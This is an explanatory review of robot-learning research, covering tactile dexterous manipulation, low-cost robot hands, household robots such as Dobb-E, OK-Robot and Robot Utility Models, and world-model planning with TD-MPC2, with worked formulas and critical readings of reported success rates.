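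T-Dex also separated 3 of 4 unfamiliar bowls and 2 of 4 unfamiliar cups, while the camera-only version separated one bowl and no cups. However, the researchers placed the objects within a 10 by 15 centimetre area covered by the demonstrations. Because the policy can only repeat recorded actions, it has no suitable action for an object far outside that area.

### Predicting how hard to grip

T-Dex used touch to recognise a situation. In *Feel the Force*, Adeniji, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a policy to choose how much force to apply. They tested it on a two-fingered gripper, so their results are evidence about gripping gently but not about coordinating many fingers.

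A person wore a glove with a magnetic touch sensor under the thumb and did each of five tasks 30 times in front of two cameras. From these recordings, the policy learned to predict the hand's path, whether to open or close, and the force $\hat{F}$ the person would have used. On the robot, a simple controller then adjusted the gripper's closure $g$ according to the measured force $F$:

$$\Delta g = k(\hat{F} - F)$$

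If the measured force is too low, the gripper closes slightly, and if it is too high, the gripper opens. The controller repeats this until the measured force is close to the target force, and the policy outputs its next action only after that. The human and robot hands can therefore have different shapes, as long as their sensors give the same reading for the same force.

The robot succeeded in 58 of 75 attempts, or 77%. It succeeded in 13 of 15 attempts each with soft bread, an egg and a bottle cap, 10 of 15 with a bag of chips, and 9 of 15 at lifting one plastic cup from a stack. A similar policy that received force readings but could only open or close the gripper succeeded 11 times, always with the bottle cap. It crushed the soft objects and lifted all the cups together. A third version, which copied the distance between the person's finger and thumb, never succeeded.

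These baselines were easy to beat on fragile objects, because a gripper that always closes fully will crush bread. The researchers did not test a gripper set to one gentle force for each task, which might have handled the bread and the egg. A policy without force readings as input lifted bread just as reliably, in 10 of 10 attempts, so the benefit of touch on that task came from the controller rather than from giving the policy force readings.

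The glove also produced better training data than remote control. When Adeniji and colleagues trained a force-predicting policy on 30 teleoperated demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 21 of 75 attempts. A remote operator has to guess the gripper's force from how the object deforms, while a person wearing the glove can feel it. A later paper, *FEEL (Force-Enhanced Egocentric Learning)* (2026), uses recordings from a force-sensing glove to train a network that predicts hand forces from video clips.

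### Simulated practice or real touch?

Simulation provides far more practice. In each round of training, Yin and colleagues collected 16 steps from each of 8,192 simulated hands. At ten steps a second, that is about 3.6 hours of experience, more than all the play data used for T-Dex. A simulated hand can also drop an object thousands of times and learn to recover. T-Dex could not learn this because it only replayed successful demonstrations.

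But simulation requires a goal that a program can score and a touch signal that a simulator can reproduce. An on/off signal is enough to keep a can turning, but it would not help much with the egg, because a gentle touch and a crushing one would produce the same signal. Touch data from real paper, plastic and bread includes the size and direction of the force, but people have to collect it for each new task.

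The two laboratories tested their methods on different tasks, so their success rates don't show which method is better. Wang's group has since used both methods, as its eFlesh tests relied on real demonstrations. Researchers are also still studying how much touch helps. *No Eyes, No Problem* (2026) examines this with a hand that rolls Baoding balls in its palm without a camera.

### A cheaper hand

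The Allegro Hand costs about $15,000 and is larger than a human hand. *RUKA* (Zorin, Guzey and colleagues, 2025), from Pinto's group, presented a 3D-printed, human-sized hand made from less than $1,300 of materials. It has five fingers, 15 joints and 11 motors, and takes about seven hours to assemble. The motors in the forearm pull the fingers closed with fishing line, and springs reopen them. RUKA held a 6-kilogram bag, compared with 3.6 kilograms for the Allegro Hand.

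These artificial tendons stretch and rub, so a motor's position does not show exactly how far a finger has bent. Expensive hands solve this with a sensor in each joint, but RUKA has none. Its designers instead put a motion-capture glove made for people on the robot hand, moved the motors at random and recorded where the fingers went. They then trained a small network for each finger to predict which motor positions would produce a desired finger position.

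When the researchers had RUKA repeat poses recorded from a RUKA hand, the tip of its thumb was off by 2 to 3 millimetres along each axis. The error was 5 to 8 millimetres for poses recorded from a person, because people's thumbs reached positions that were not in the training data. When the researchers used the network on a second RUKA, the fingertip positions differed by about 3 millimetres on average, so each new hand may not need its own training.

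RUKA's designers also used reinforcement learning to correct movements copied from human video. The hand learned to flip a cube and to pick up and drop bread in about 45 minutes each, but the paper gives no success rates.

Its successor costs less than $1,500 and adds a wrist with two degrees of freedom and motors that spread the fingers. *Ruka-v2* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the learned controller, the original hand's main innovation, because the glove was too expensive for many laboratories. The new controller assumes that a joint's angle changes in proportion to the motor's position. Its error averaged 8.3 degrees overall and 12.8 degrees at the index finger's knuckle, enough to move the tip of a straight 8-centimetre finger by about 1.8 centimetres. A remote operator can correct such errors by eye, and a policy can sometimes learn to allow for them, but they would matter for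 work that needs millimetre precision.

Ten members of the laboratory used the original hand and Ruka-v2 to perform three tasks by remote control. With Ruka-v2, they took 51.3% less time and their success rate was 21.2% higher. One task favoured the new hand because it involved taking a pen from a holder using finger-spreading joints that the original lacked. Ruka-v2 can also use eFlesh fingertips, although Liu and colleagues have yet to measure the magnetic interference between them. The paper, published in March 2026, lists Pinto's affiliation as NYU and declares no competing interests.

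Commercial hands have also advanced, but they cost much more. According to Liu and colleagues, the Sharpa Wave has 22 motorised joints and built-in touch sensing, reportedly costs about $50,000, and lasts for more than 2.5 million cycles. They ran Ruka-v2 for five hours without it overheating, which would be only 9,000 cycles at one every two seconds, so its long-term durability is unknown. Durability matters for any robot meant to work every day. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, a November 2026 survey, cites a Chinese article whose title calls durability the weak point of dexterous hands.

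### Designing the hand and its controller together

RUKA's designers assumed that a robot hand should resemble a human one. Wang's group tested that assumption in *House of Dextra*, whose authors include Anya Zorin, joint first author of *RUKA*. Fay, Djapri and colleagues (2025) let a program choose the number of fingers, their length and position, the number of joints and the shape of the fingertips. The program looked for the hand $G$ that scored highest when controlled by the best policy for it:

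$$G^* = \arg\max_G \; J(\pi_G^*, G)$$

$J$ is the expected total reward and $\pi_G^*$ is the best policy for hand $G$. Training a new policy for every candidate would take too long, so the researchers trained shared policies on thousands of random hands and gave each policy a description of the hand it was controlling. They used these policies to compare about 2,000 designs, then trained further on the best one. The search, printing, assembly and transfer to a physical hand took about 21 hours.

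For turning objects, the search produced a design with three fingers spaced around a circular palm. Using only its joint positions, with no camera or touch sensors, the physical hand turned 15 of 17 unfamiliar objects through a full circle within a minute. A five-fingered, human-like hand made from the same parts turned 3 of them.

This complicates Yin and colleagues' finding that touch was essential. The Allegro Hand could barely turn anything without touch sensors, but a hand better shaped for the task could turn objects without them. The two results are not directly comparable because the objects and scoring differed. Still, some of the benefit of the Allegro Hand's touch sensors may have come from making up for its unsuitable shape.

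In simulation, the best hands for grasping had five fingers, and flipping objects required different fingertips, so the three-fingered design is not better in general. Fay and colleagues optimised each hand for one task and acknowledged that they had not looked for a design that could do several. The human-like hand was also only one example, and a better one might have scored higher.

A human-like hand suits a household robot, which can't change hands for every chore, and it can also copy people more directly. A company that records people's hand movements, as ARI did, would have more trouble retargeting them to a hand with three fingers in a circle. Researchers are now trying to combine the two approaches. *Generating Robot Hands from Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses recordings of people to design the hand itself, and *Aero Hand Open* (2026) presents a tendon-driven hand designed to be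 easy to simulate, which could make simulated practice more useful for cheap hands like RUKA.

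## How did Pinto's research bring robots into ordinary homes?

Most robot-learning experiments take place in laboratories, where researchers can control the objects, lighting and camera position in a way they can't in homes. Pinto first took robots into homes while at Carnegie Mellon, and his group at NYU later built three systems for homes. This is the part of his research closest to the household work that ARI reportedly had in mind.

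### Robots that collect their own data

The work grew out of an experiment in which a robot practised 50,000 grasps. In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) scattered objects on a table in front of a two-armed Baxter robot and let it practise for eight to ten hours a day. Each time, the robot picked a random point near an object and a random angle for its gripper, closed the gripper there and raised the gripper 20 centimetres. A force sensor then showed whether the gripper was holding anything, so nobody had to label the results.

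Random grasps succeeded 8% of the time. After about 40,000 of them, the researchers trained a network on the results and used it to choose roughly 7,000 more, and the success rate rose to 38%. The failures were especially useful because the network had wrongly predicted that those grasps would work. About 2,000 chosen grasps improved its accuracy more than 20,000 random ones had.

The network also had to allow for objects that a gripper can hold in several ways. Suppose a gripper can hold a square box with its fingers at 0° or at 90°. A network that predicts a single angle may settle on the average, 45°, and close on the corners. Pinto and Gupta instead divided the half-turn of possible angles into 18 directions, 10 degrees apart. For a small patch of the image $P$, the network gave a separate probability of success $\hat{p}_j(P)$ for each direction $j$. The robot compared many patches and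 used the best combination:

$$(P^*, j^*) = \arg\max_{P,\,j} \; \hat{p}_j(P)$$

In physical tests, the robot lifted new objects 66% of the time and familiar objects in new positions 73% of the time. More data helped, but only slightly after the first 20,000 attempts.

All of those attempts took place at the same white table. In *Robot Learning in Homes*, Gupta, Murali, Pinto and colleagues (2018) suspected that this lack of variety was why extra data had stopped helping. They mounted small arms on wheeled bases, for less than $3,000 per robot, and collected about 28,000 grasps in six homes. They then tested the resulting model in three other homes, on 20 new objects in four orientations each.

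The model trained in homes grasped successfully 62% of the time, compared with 18% for a model trained on the Baxter's laboratory data and 29% for DexNet, an established grasping system. DexNet relied on precise depth images, which are hard to get from a cheap camera in a sunlit room.

The gap between 62% and 18% overstates the benefit of collecting data in homes, because the laboratory data came from a different robot and the home model had an extra component to deal with inaccurate motors. A fairer test used the same cheap robots and the same basic network for both. In predicting whether recorded grasps in homes had succeeded, the version trained in homes was right 69.9% of the time and the one trained in a laboratory 56.5%, a smaller but still substantial advantage. Home training also carried over to the laboratory better than laboratory training carried over to homes. On the Baxter's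 own data, the basic network trained in homes scored 71.5%, compared with 76.9% for the network trained on that robot.

The extra component dealt with a problem specific to cheap robots. If the robot aims at a cup's handle but its hand lands a centimetre to the left, it records a failure for the wrong spot. A second network therefore estimated where the hand had really gone, choosing among nine neighbouring patches:

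$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} P(\text{success at patch } i)\; P(\text{hand landed on patch } i)$$

For example, suppose the hand had a 70% chance of landing on the handle, where a grasp works 90% of the time, and a 30% chance of landing beside it, where a grasp works 10% of the time. The predicted success rate would be $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 66\%$. A failed grasp would then be only partial evidence against grasping the handle. With this component, a model trained on the home data grasped 78% of objects on an accurate industrial arm, compared with 56% without it.

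Grasping suits this kind of practice because a sensor can detect whether it worked, but no simple sensor can check whether a robot has poured a drink properly. For later systems, Pinto's group mostly turned to human demonstrations, citing safety as a reason.

### Two right answers, one wrong average

Policies trained with a squared loss have the same trouble with movements, such as reaching round a bottle. Suppose the obstacle is 12 centimetres wide, and half the demonstrations move 10 centimetres left ($-10$) and half 10 centimetres right ($+10$). If the policy predicts a sideways movement $a$, its average squared error is

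$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+10)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-10)^2 = a^2 + 100$$

which is smallest at $a = 0$, straight into the obstacle. An uneven split doesn't necessarily help. If 70% of the demonstrations go left, the best prediction is $-4$, and the obstacle extends 6 centimetres to each side.

Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Transformers*, addressed this with a method called BeT. It has three steps:

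1. Before training, a standard clustering program sorts all the demonstrated actions into $k$ groups and finds the centre of each, $A_1, \dots, A_k$.
2. The policy looks at the last few observations and gives a probability for each group, along with a correction $\delta_j$ to each centre.
3. The robot picks a group at random according to those probabilities and carries out $a = A_j + \delta_j$.

In the example, the centres are $-10$ and $+10$, each with a probability of 50%. If the policy picks left and the obstacle is a little wider than usual, a correction of $-1$ gives $-11$. The next run may go right, but no run takes the average of the two centres.

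Training compares the demonstrated action $a$ only with the group $j^*$ that it belongs to:

$$L_{\text{correction}} = \lVert a - (A_{j^*} + \delta_{j^*}) \rVert^2$$

Without this restriction, demonstrations that went right would also adjust the correction for left and pull it back towards the middle. Including several past observations in the policy's input also helps. With only the current observation, the policy might switch from left to right between one moment and the next, but it is more likely to continue left if the input shows that it has already started that way.

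Shafiullah and colleagues tested BeT only in simulation. In one task, an arm had to push two blocks into two squares in any order. BeT finished in 71% of 1,000 runs, and none of the six other methods did. In a kitchen test, BeT completed at least four jobs in a row 44% of the time, compared with 24% for the best alternative. But averaging doesn't ruin every task that has more than one solution. In a driving test with two possible routes, the plain squared-error policy reached the goal in 98% of runs, as often as BeT did.

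BeT's weakness was its clustering. If $k$ is too small, different movements end up in one group, and if it is too large, one movement splits into several. Clustering also works poorly when an action involves many joints or covers several time steps.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions*, replaced the fixed groups with learned ones and called the result VQ-BeT. A network first compresses an action, or a short sequence of actions, into a list of numbers $x$. It then approximates $x$ with one entry from each of two learned tables:

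$$x \approx e^{(1)}_{c_1} + e^{(2)}_{c_2}$$

An entry from one table captures the broad movement, and an entry from the other captures most of the rest. Two tables of 16 entries can represent $16 \times 16 = 256$ combinations. The policy predicts the two entries, a decoder converts their sum back into an action, and a final correction restores the fine detail, as in BeT.

Lee and colleagues tried this on a Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, in kitchen settings. They compared it mainly with a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them into an action over several passes.

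| Tasks | VQ-BeT | Diffusion policy | Plain behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five single steps, such as closing a fridge | 47 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Three two-step tasks | 19 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Four tasks of three or four steps | 22 of 40 | 6 of 40 | not tested |

VQ-BeT's advantage appeared only on longer tasks. When it had to close both the fridge and the toaster, it closed the fridge first on some runs and the toaster first on others, so it had learned both orders.

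VQ-BeT was also far faster, needing about 0.2 seconds per action on the robot's own computer, compared with 5.2 seconds for the diffusion policy. This gap was partly due to the robot. Diffusion policies normally save time by action chunking, but the Stretch's motors were so imprecise that executing even three commands without a new image took it outside its training data. Chunking therefore failed completely on this robot, although it had helped greatly in the simulated tests by Lazzati and colleagues.

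### Dobb-E: a new task in half an hour

VQ-BeT's kitchen tests used hardware from Dobb-E, a system that Pinto's group had already tested in people's homes. *On Bringing Robots Home* (Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues, 2023) describes how a person teaches the robot with the Stick, a $25 reacher-grabber of the kind used to pick things up without bending down, with an iPhone attached. The phone records colour images, depth and its own movement 30 times a second, so nobody has to steer a robot to record a demonstration. An identical mount holds an iPhone on the Stretch's wrist, so the gripper looks nearly the same in both sets of images, which removes much of the embodiment gap.

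Volunteers used the Stick to record 5,620 demonstrations, totalling 13 hours, in 22 New York homes. The researchers used these recordings only to train a vision network, which learned to describe household scenes but not to act in them. To teach a task in a new home, a person recorded about 24 demonstrations in five minutes, and the system trained on them for about 20 minutes. This produced a policy for that one task in that one home. The policy was trained by ordinary behaviour cloning with a squared loss, without BeT's groups, and took only the latest image as input.

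The tests took 30 days and covered 109 tasks in 10 homes in and around New York. The robot tried each task 10 times and succeeded in 81% of attempts. It succeeded at least half the time on 102 of the tasks.

The average includes many easy movements. The robot succeeded every time at closing air fryers and flipping cushions, and nearly every time at closing drawers. It succeeded only 56% of the time at picking up an object and placing it elsewhere when this required turning the gripper in several directions.

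The failures show how small details of a home can defeat a policy:

- One air fryer had a shiny handle. It confused the depth sensor and reflected the demonstrator during teaching but the robot during the test, and all 10 attempts failed.
- At another air fryer, the shadow of the robot's own arm made the policy behave erratically. Turning on an overhead light solved the problem.
- Opening a vertical blind at a dark window worked 2 times in 10. When the researchers removed the depth readings, which were very noisy there, it worked 10 times in 10.
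- When the robot had to move an object between two similar shelves, the view just after picking it up matched the view just before putting it down. The policy, which had no memory, kept moving and failed all 10 times. With a red book on the second shelf as a landmark, it succeeded 7 times.
- The Stretch could not work above about 1 metre, and pulling hard on a high door handle tipped it over instead of opening the door.

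Better data would help with the shadow, and a policy with memory should help with the shelves. No training can fix the problems caused by the robot's height and weight.

Teaching the robot also took practice. Two beginners each collected demonstrations for two tasks in the laboratory. The policies trained on their first tasks succeeded 10% and 0% of the time, and those trained on their second tasks succeeded 70% and 90% of the time. So "five minutes of teaching" is realistic for someone who has learned to use the Stick, but perhaps not for a new owner.

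The tasks were also very short, with demonstrations averaging less than four seconds. When Shafiullah and colleagues tried longer tasks in their laboratory, the robot put a cup in a drawer and closed it in 6 of 10 attempts, but put a muffin in a toaster oven in only 1. Its most common failure was not letting go of the object.

### OK-Robot: combining models that already exist

Could a robot do useful work in a new home without any demonstrations? Liu, Orru and colleagues (2024), in *OK-Robot*, tried this for one kind of job, moving a named object to a named place. They trained nothing themselves. They connected publicly available models for recognising and grasping objects with hand-written rules for everything in between. The system works as follows:

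1. A person films the room with an iPhone, which takes less than a minute. Software detects the objects and builds a three-dimensional map with cells 5 centimetres wide. Each occupied cell stores a list of numbers describing what is there.
2. The user names an object. A model trained on images and captions converts the name into the same kind of list, and the software finds the cell that matches it best.
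3. The robot plans a route and chooses where to stop. It has to be near enough to reach the object, but with space to move its arm and a safe distance from furniture.
4. A grasping model called AnyGrasp proposes grasps for everything in view. A further model outlines the requested object, and the software discards the grasps outside that outline.
5. The robot finds the destination in the same way, moves its gripper above it and lets go.

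In step 4, the software favors horizontal grasps because they are less sensitive to small calibration errors, which tend to build up as researchers move the robot from home to home. Such adjustments take no machine learning, but Liu and colleagues considered them crucial to making the parts work together.

The researchers took the robot to 10 homes and ran 171 pick-and-drop tests on objects found there. It succeeded in 58.5% of them. The success rate rose to 82.4% after the researchers cleared clutter, moved objects within the robot's reach, and excluded those that were ambiguous or too awkward to grip. The lower figure better indicates how the robot would do in an unprepared home.

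For comparison, the winner of a 2023 competition in a similar task succeeded 33% of the time. The conditions differed, so the size of the improvement is only approximate.

No single fault caused most of the failures. The map returned the wrong object in 9.3% of runs, AnyGrasp proposed a grasp that was hard for the robot to execute in 8.0%, and hardware trouble ended 7.5%. The map was sensitive to wording, finding a "grey eyeglass box" but not a "grey eye glass box". The gripper had trouble with flat objects such as books and chocolate bars, and the extended arm could lift only 1 kilogram, too little for a full bottle of dish soap.

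These faults compound because OK-Robot carried out its steps in a fixed order and never checked whether each one had worked. If finding, grasping and dropping each succeed 80% of the time, the whole job succeeds $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$ of the time. The map also did not change after the initial scan, so if someone moved a cup to another room, the robot would still go to the cup's old location.

### Robot Utility Models: no teaching in the new home

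Dobb-E needed new demonstrations in every home, and OK-Robot could only move objects. In *Robot Utility Models*, Etukuru, Naka and colleagues (2024) wanted policies that could also open things and would work in new homes without further training. They chose five tasks: opening cabinet doors, opening drawers, pulling a tissue from a box, picking up a paper bag, and standing a fallen bottle upright.

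For most tasks, they used an improved Stick to collect about 1,000 demonstrations across about 40 settings. They then trained one VQ-BeT policy per task. At 24 demonstrations per home, Dobb-E would need about as many to learn the same task in 42 homes, so the larger collection saves effort only if the policy works in many places.

The researchers tested each policy 10 times in each of five new settings, for a total of 250 attempts across all the policies. Some settings were unfamiliar kitchens, while others used newly bought furniture or objects. The policies succeeded 74.4% of the time on the first try.

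Etukuru and colleagues then added a way to detect failure, which OK-Robot had lacked. After each attempt, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, checked frames from the robot's camera to determine whether the task was done. If not, the robot returned to its starting position and tried again, up to 10 times. Retrying raised the success rate to 90%, with rates of 84% to 94% on individual tasks. Successful runs needed 1.31 tries on average.

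In principle, retrying should have helped even more. If each attempt had an independent 74.4% chance of success and the judge made no mistakes, two attempts would reach $1 - 0.256^2 \approx 93\%$ and three would reach 98%. But GPT-4o misclassified a failed attempt as a success in 4.8% of runs, which accounts for about half of the remaining errors. The attempts also aren't independent, since a handle that is hard to grip the first time will probably be hard to grip the second time. Newer models would presumably be better judges, but they wouldn't help when a bottle has rolled off the table, because retrying depends on the scene staying much the same after a failed attempt.

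The paper's most useful result for other developers is that varied demonstrations can train a better policy than the same number of less varied ones. For the bottle task, the researchers compared two collections of equal size, one with about 25 demonstrations in each of many settings and the other with about 200 in each of five or six. The policy trained on the less varied collection performed 50% worse. For opening doors, both collections worked well, probably because cabinet doors look more alike. Skilled demonstrators also produced better policies than inexperienced ones, and mixing in the weaker demonstrations sometimes made a policy worse.

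The choice of algorithm mattered less. VQ-BeT and a diffusion policy performed about equally well on most tasks, and simpler methods were not far behind on the two tasks where the researchers tried them. This weakens the case for BeT's approach to alternative actions, at least for tasks as short as opening a drawer, which can't be done in many different ways. The results are consistent with those of Lee and colleagues, in which VQ-BeT pulled ahead only when the robot had several things to do.

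| System | What it needed in a new home | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobb-E | About 24 demonstrations and 20 minutes of training per task | 109 tasks in 10 homes, 10 attempts each | 81% |
| OK-Robot | A phone scan of the room | 171 pick-and-drop attempts in 10 homes | 58.5% as found, 82.4% after tidying |
| Robot Utility Models | No new training | 5 tasks in 25 new settings, 10 attempts each | 74.4% on the first try, 90% with retries |

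These rates can't be used to rank the three systems because their tasks differed. OK-Robot had to find the object and drive to it, while the other two started with the robot facing its target.

### What the home tests left out

A household chore consists of many such movements. To clear a table, a robot has to decide what belongs in the sink, make several trips, open the dishwasher, and deal with whatever it drops. With Dobb-E's 81% success rate at each step, a robot would finish a ten-step chore about 12% of the time if the steps were independent and it never retried.

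Long tasks are the best-documented limitation, since the group's own results got worse as tasks got longer. There is less evidence about how the robots behave around people. The success rates measure whether a robot moved an object or opened a door, not whether it would stop for a child who reached into the same drawer. Dobb-E's developers also reported that the robot sometimes pressed too hard or too lightly, because neither the Stick nor the robot's gripper could sense force. The group's later research on touch addresses that problem, though mostly in experiments on laboratory tables.

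The tests also depended on the researchers' presence. In the Dobb-E trials, they put the robot and the objects back by hand after every attempt. A robot working alone would have to start each job from whatever state the last one left. It would also have to recharge, since the Stretch's battery lasted up to two hours. Etukuru and colleagues had the robot return to its starting position automatically, but someone still had to reset objects such as a bottle.

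Another limit is the choice of tasks. The researchers excluded tasks the hardware could not do, such as opening doors with round knobs. This is reasonable in research on learning, but it means the 90% success rate applies only to household jobs that suit a two-fingered gripper.

### Household robots in 2026

Pinto's group has since worked on both the map and the robot. Liu, Pinto and five others developed DynaMem, which lets a robot update its memory of its surroundings as they change, something OK-Robot could not do. *YOR* (2026), whose authors include Pinto, Shafiullah and Cui, presents a new mobile manipulator, a robot that can move around and handle objects. Better hardware could help a good deal, because many of the earlier failures came from the Stretch's limited reach, strength and gripper.

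The group has also looked for demonstrations that are easier to collect. Its Point Policy and EgoZero projects train robots on recordings of people, made without a robot. *MoCaP* (2026) builds on this line of research, citing both OK-Robot and YOR, and uses videos of people for zero-shot mobile manipulation.

The best current evidence on complete household tasks comes from companies. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the humanoid developer Figure AI reported that its robot completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. The company ran the test itself, so the result calls for caution, but it scored strictly, counting any attempt in which someone had to step in for safety as a failure.

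The 56% success rate is probably a better result than those from NYU's much cheaper robots, even though it is lower, because a whole task is harder than a single movement. A five-step task with independent steps would need about 89% success on each step to reach 56% overall. Robot Utility Models achieved close to 89%, but its policies needed retries and started in front of the right drawer. A robot that fails almost half its tasks is still far from ready to work unsupervised.

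Robots on sale today deal with this by relying on people. The manufacturer 1X sells its NEO humanoid with remote supervision by a company expert for chores the robot can't yet do alone. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an assessment by MIT Technology Review that NEO still needs a remote operator for most tasks. Besides controlling the robot, the operator works out details that a request doesn't specify. Someone who asks a robot to tidy the living room but leave the children's puzzle out doesn't say which objects to move, what steps to take or when the room counts as tidy. OK-Robot needed the user to name the object and its destination, and the other two NYU systems needed someone to choose the task and put the robot in front of it.

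## What did Wang's research on vision and world models add, at UC San Diego and Nvidia?

Wang's group at UC San Diego worked on predicting, before a robot moves, what the movement would do to an object. This could let a robot reject a grasp that would tip a cup over. The NYU household robots could open a drawer or pick up a cup, but they didn't make such predictions. With colleagues at Nvidia, Wang also worked on models that estimate where things are and follow written directions.

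Little is public about Wang's job at Nvidia. His author page on Nvidia's research site lists only the company's name, an interest in computer vision and 13 papers, with no job title or dates. The papers span 2020 to 2024, but he may have written some of them at the university with Nvidia co-authors. UC San Diego's profile of him mentions a fellowship from Nvidia but no job there.

Wang may have left Nvidia around the time he founded ARI in May 2025, judging by the affiliations on his papers. *NaVILA* (Cheng, Ji and colleagues, 2024), posted in December, lists him under both UC San Diego and Nvidia. *3D Aware Region Prompted Vision Language Model* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025), posted the following September, lists him only under the university, although most of his co-authors were at Nvidia. This is weak evidence, because authors don't always update their affiliations promptly.

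### Learning from video without labels

Wang began in computer vision. In *Non-local Neural Networks* (2018), Wang and three co-authors gave networks a way to compare distant parts of a video directly:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C}\sum_j f(x_i, x_j)\, g(x_j)$$

Here $x_i$ describes what is at position $i$, $f$ measures how closely positions $i$ and $j$ are related, $g$ determines what position $j$ contributes, and $C$ keeps the total in a sensible range. The sum covers every position in every frame, so the network can connect a cup at the left edge of one frame with the same cup at the right edge of a later one. The network still learned from videos that people had labelled.

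*Learning Correspondence from the Cycle-consistency of Time* (2019), which Wang wrote with Allan Jabri and Alexei Efros, describes a way to train a network to track image patches through video without labels. A program picks a small patch of a frame, such as a cup's handle, tracks it backward through earlier frames, and then tracks it forward to the starting frame. Correct tracking returns to the starting point, so the distance between the start and end points can serve as the error. If the patch started at pixel (100, 80) and the tracker came back to (112, 75), the error is 13 pixels, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. The signal is imperfect because a hand may cover the handle, and a mistake in forward tracking can cancel one made in backward tracking.

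### Planning inside a learned model

Tracking shows where a cup went. To plan, a robot also needs to predict where the cup would go if the robot pushed it. Nicklas Hansen, Wang and Hao Su developed a method for this in 2022 called TD-MPC, short for temporal difference learning for model predictive control. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, made it more stable and much larger. It has five learned parts:

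- An encoder $h$ compresses the observation $o_t$ into a list of numbers, $z_t$.
- A dynamics network predicts the next list, $\hat{z}_{t+1}$, from $z_t$ and an action.
- A reward network $R$ predicts the immediate reward for that action.
- A value network $Q$ estimates the total discounted reward from that point on.
- A policy $p$ suggests a promising action, which gives the planner somewhere to start.

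TD-MPC2 predicts a compressed list of numbers instead of the next camera image. A 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, and most of them may describe background, such as the wall behind a cup. The compressed list only has to contain what is needed to predict later lists, rewards and values. Hansen and colleagues argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and doesn't necessarily lead to better control.

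The model learns from recordings of the robot's own attempts. For a sequence of $H$ steps, training reduces three kinds of error together:

$$L = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \lambda^t \left( \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - h(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2 + e_t^{\text{reward}} + e_t^{\text{value}} \right)$$

The first term compares the predicted list with the encoding of what happened, and $\lambda$ gives later steps less weight. An encoder could make this term zero by giving every observation the same useless description. To discourage that, training treats $h(o_{t+1})$ as a fixed target.

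The value network has no recorded answer to copy, because a short recording doesn't contain all the future rewards. Its target is the reward just received plus its own discounted estimate for the next state:

$$q_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q(z_{t+1}, p(z_{t+1}))$$

If a step earns a reward of 0.2, the next state has an estimated value of 5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target is $0.2 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.7$, so a current estimate of 4 would move up. This correction from one estimate to the next is the "temporal difference" in the name.

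To choose a movement, the planner draws many candidate action sequences from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. It runs each sequence through the model and searches for the curve with the highest expected score:

$$\mu^*, \sigma^* = \arg\max_{\mu,\sigma} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)} \left[ \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \gamma^i R(z_{t+i}, a_{t+i}) + \gamma^H Q(z_{t+H}, a_{t+H}) \right]$$

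Suppose a robot earns reward for getting its hand close to a cup and then much more for lifting it. It looks two steps ahead, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A fast reach would earn 1.0 and then 0.5, but the model predicts that the hand will knock the cup, leaving a state worth only 2. A slow reach would earn 0 and then 0.2, but leave the hand well placed, in a state worth 5. The scores are

$$\text{fast: } 1.0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.81 \times 2 = 3.07$$

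$$\text{slow: } 0 + 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.81 \times 5 = 4.23$$

The slow reach wins only because of the last term. Without the value network, the fast reach would win by 1.45 to 0.18.

The planner then averages the sequences, giving better ones more weight. If the fast reach starts by moving the hand 4 centimetres and the slow one by 1, and their weights are 0.1 and 0.9, the new mean is 1.3 centimetres. The planner draws new sequences around that mean and repeats the process a fixed number of times. Averaging can cause the same left-or-right problem as a squared loss, but the planner may correct it in the next round of scoring.

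Finally, the robot executes only the first action, takes a new observation and plans again, using the rest of the old plan as a starting point. If the cup has slipped, the robot plans from the cup's new position. Frequent replanning gives prediction errors less time to grow, but it takes more computation than using a policy that outputs an action directly.

### From 104 tasks to one model for many

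Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects and controlling a realistic model of human muscles. The hardest walking tasks involved a dog with 38 action dimensions. TD-MPC2 used the same training settings for every task, while the original TD-MPC and SAC, a standard method without a world model, had settings chosen for each task. TD-MPC2 still learned from less practice and scored higher in all four collections of tasks. On ten tasks with camera images as input, it only matched the best existing methods.

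They then trained single models on 80 tasks at once, using 545 million recorded steps from 240 separate TD-MPC2 agents. The score below averages success rates and scaled rewards, with a maximum of 100.

| Parameters | Training time on one consumer graphics card | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.7 days | 16.0 |
| 5 million | 4.2 days | 49.5 |
| 19 million | 5.3 days | 57.1 |
| 48 million | 12 days | 68.0 |
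| 317 million | 33 days | 70.6 |

They concluded that performance had not levelled off. The last row suggests it nearly had, since a model more than six times as large gained only 2.6 points. The low training cost is more encouraging, because a 20-person startup could easily afford it.

None of these tests used a physical robot. Hansen and colleagues warned that a learned model in full control of a robot could fail catastrophically without additional safety checks. Wang's publication list does include *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (2023), written with Hansen and others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest methods of its kind, but lists reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems.

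Newt, the successor to the 80-task model, practices 200 simulated tasks at once, with a written instruction for each. Its predecessor learned only from existing recordings. Newt first learns from 10 to 40 demonstrations per task, then improves all its skills through trial and error. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) describes the model. The paper was posted in November 2025 and published at the ICLR conference in 2026.

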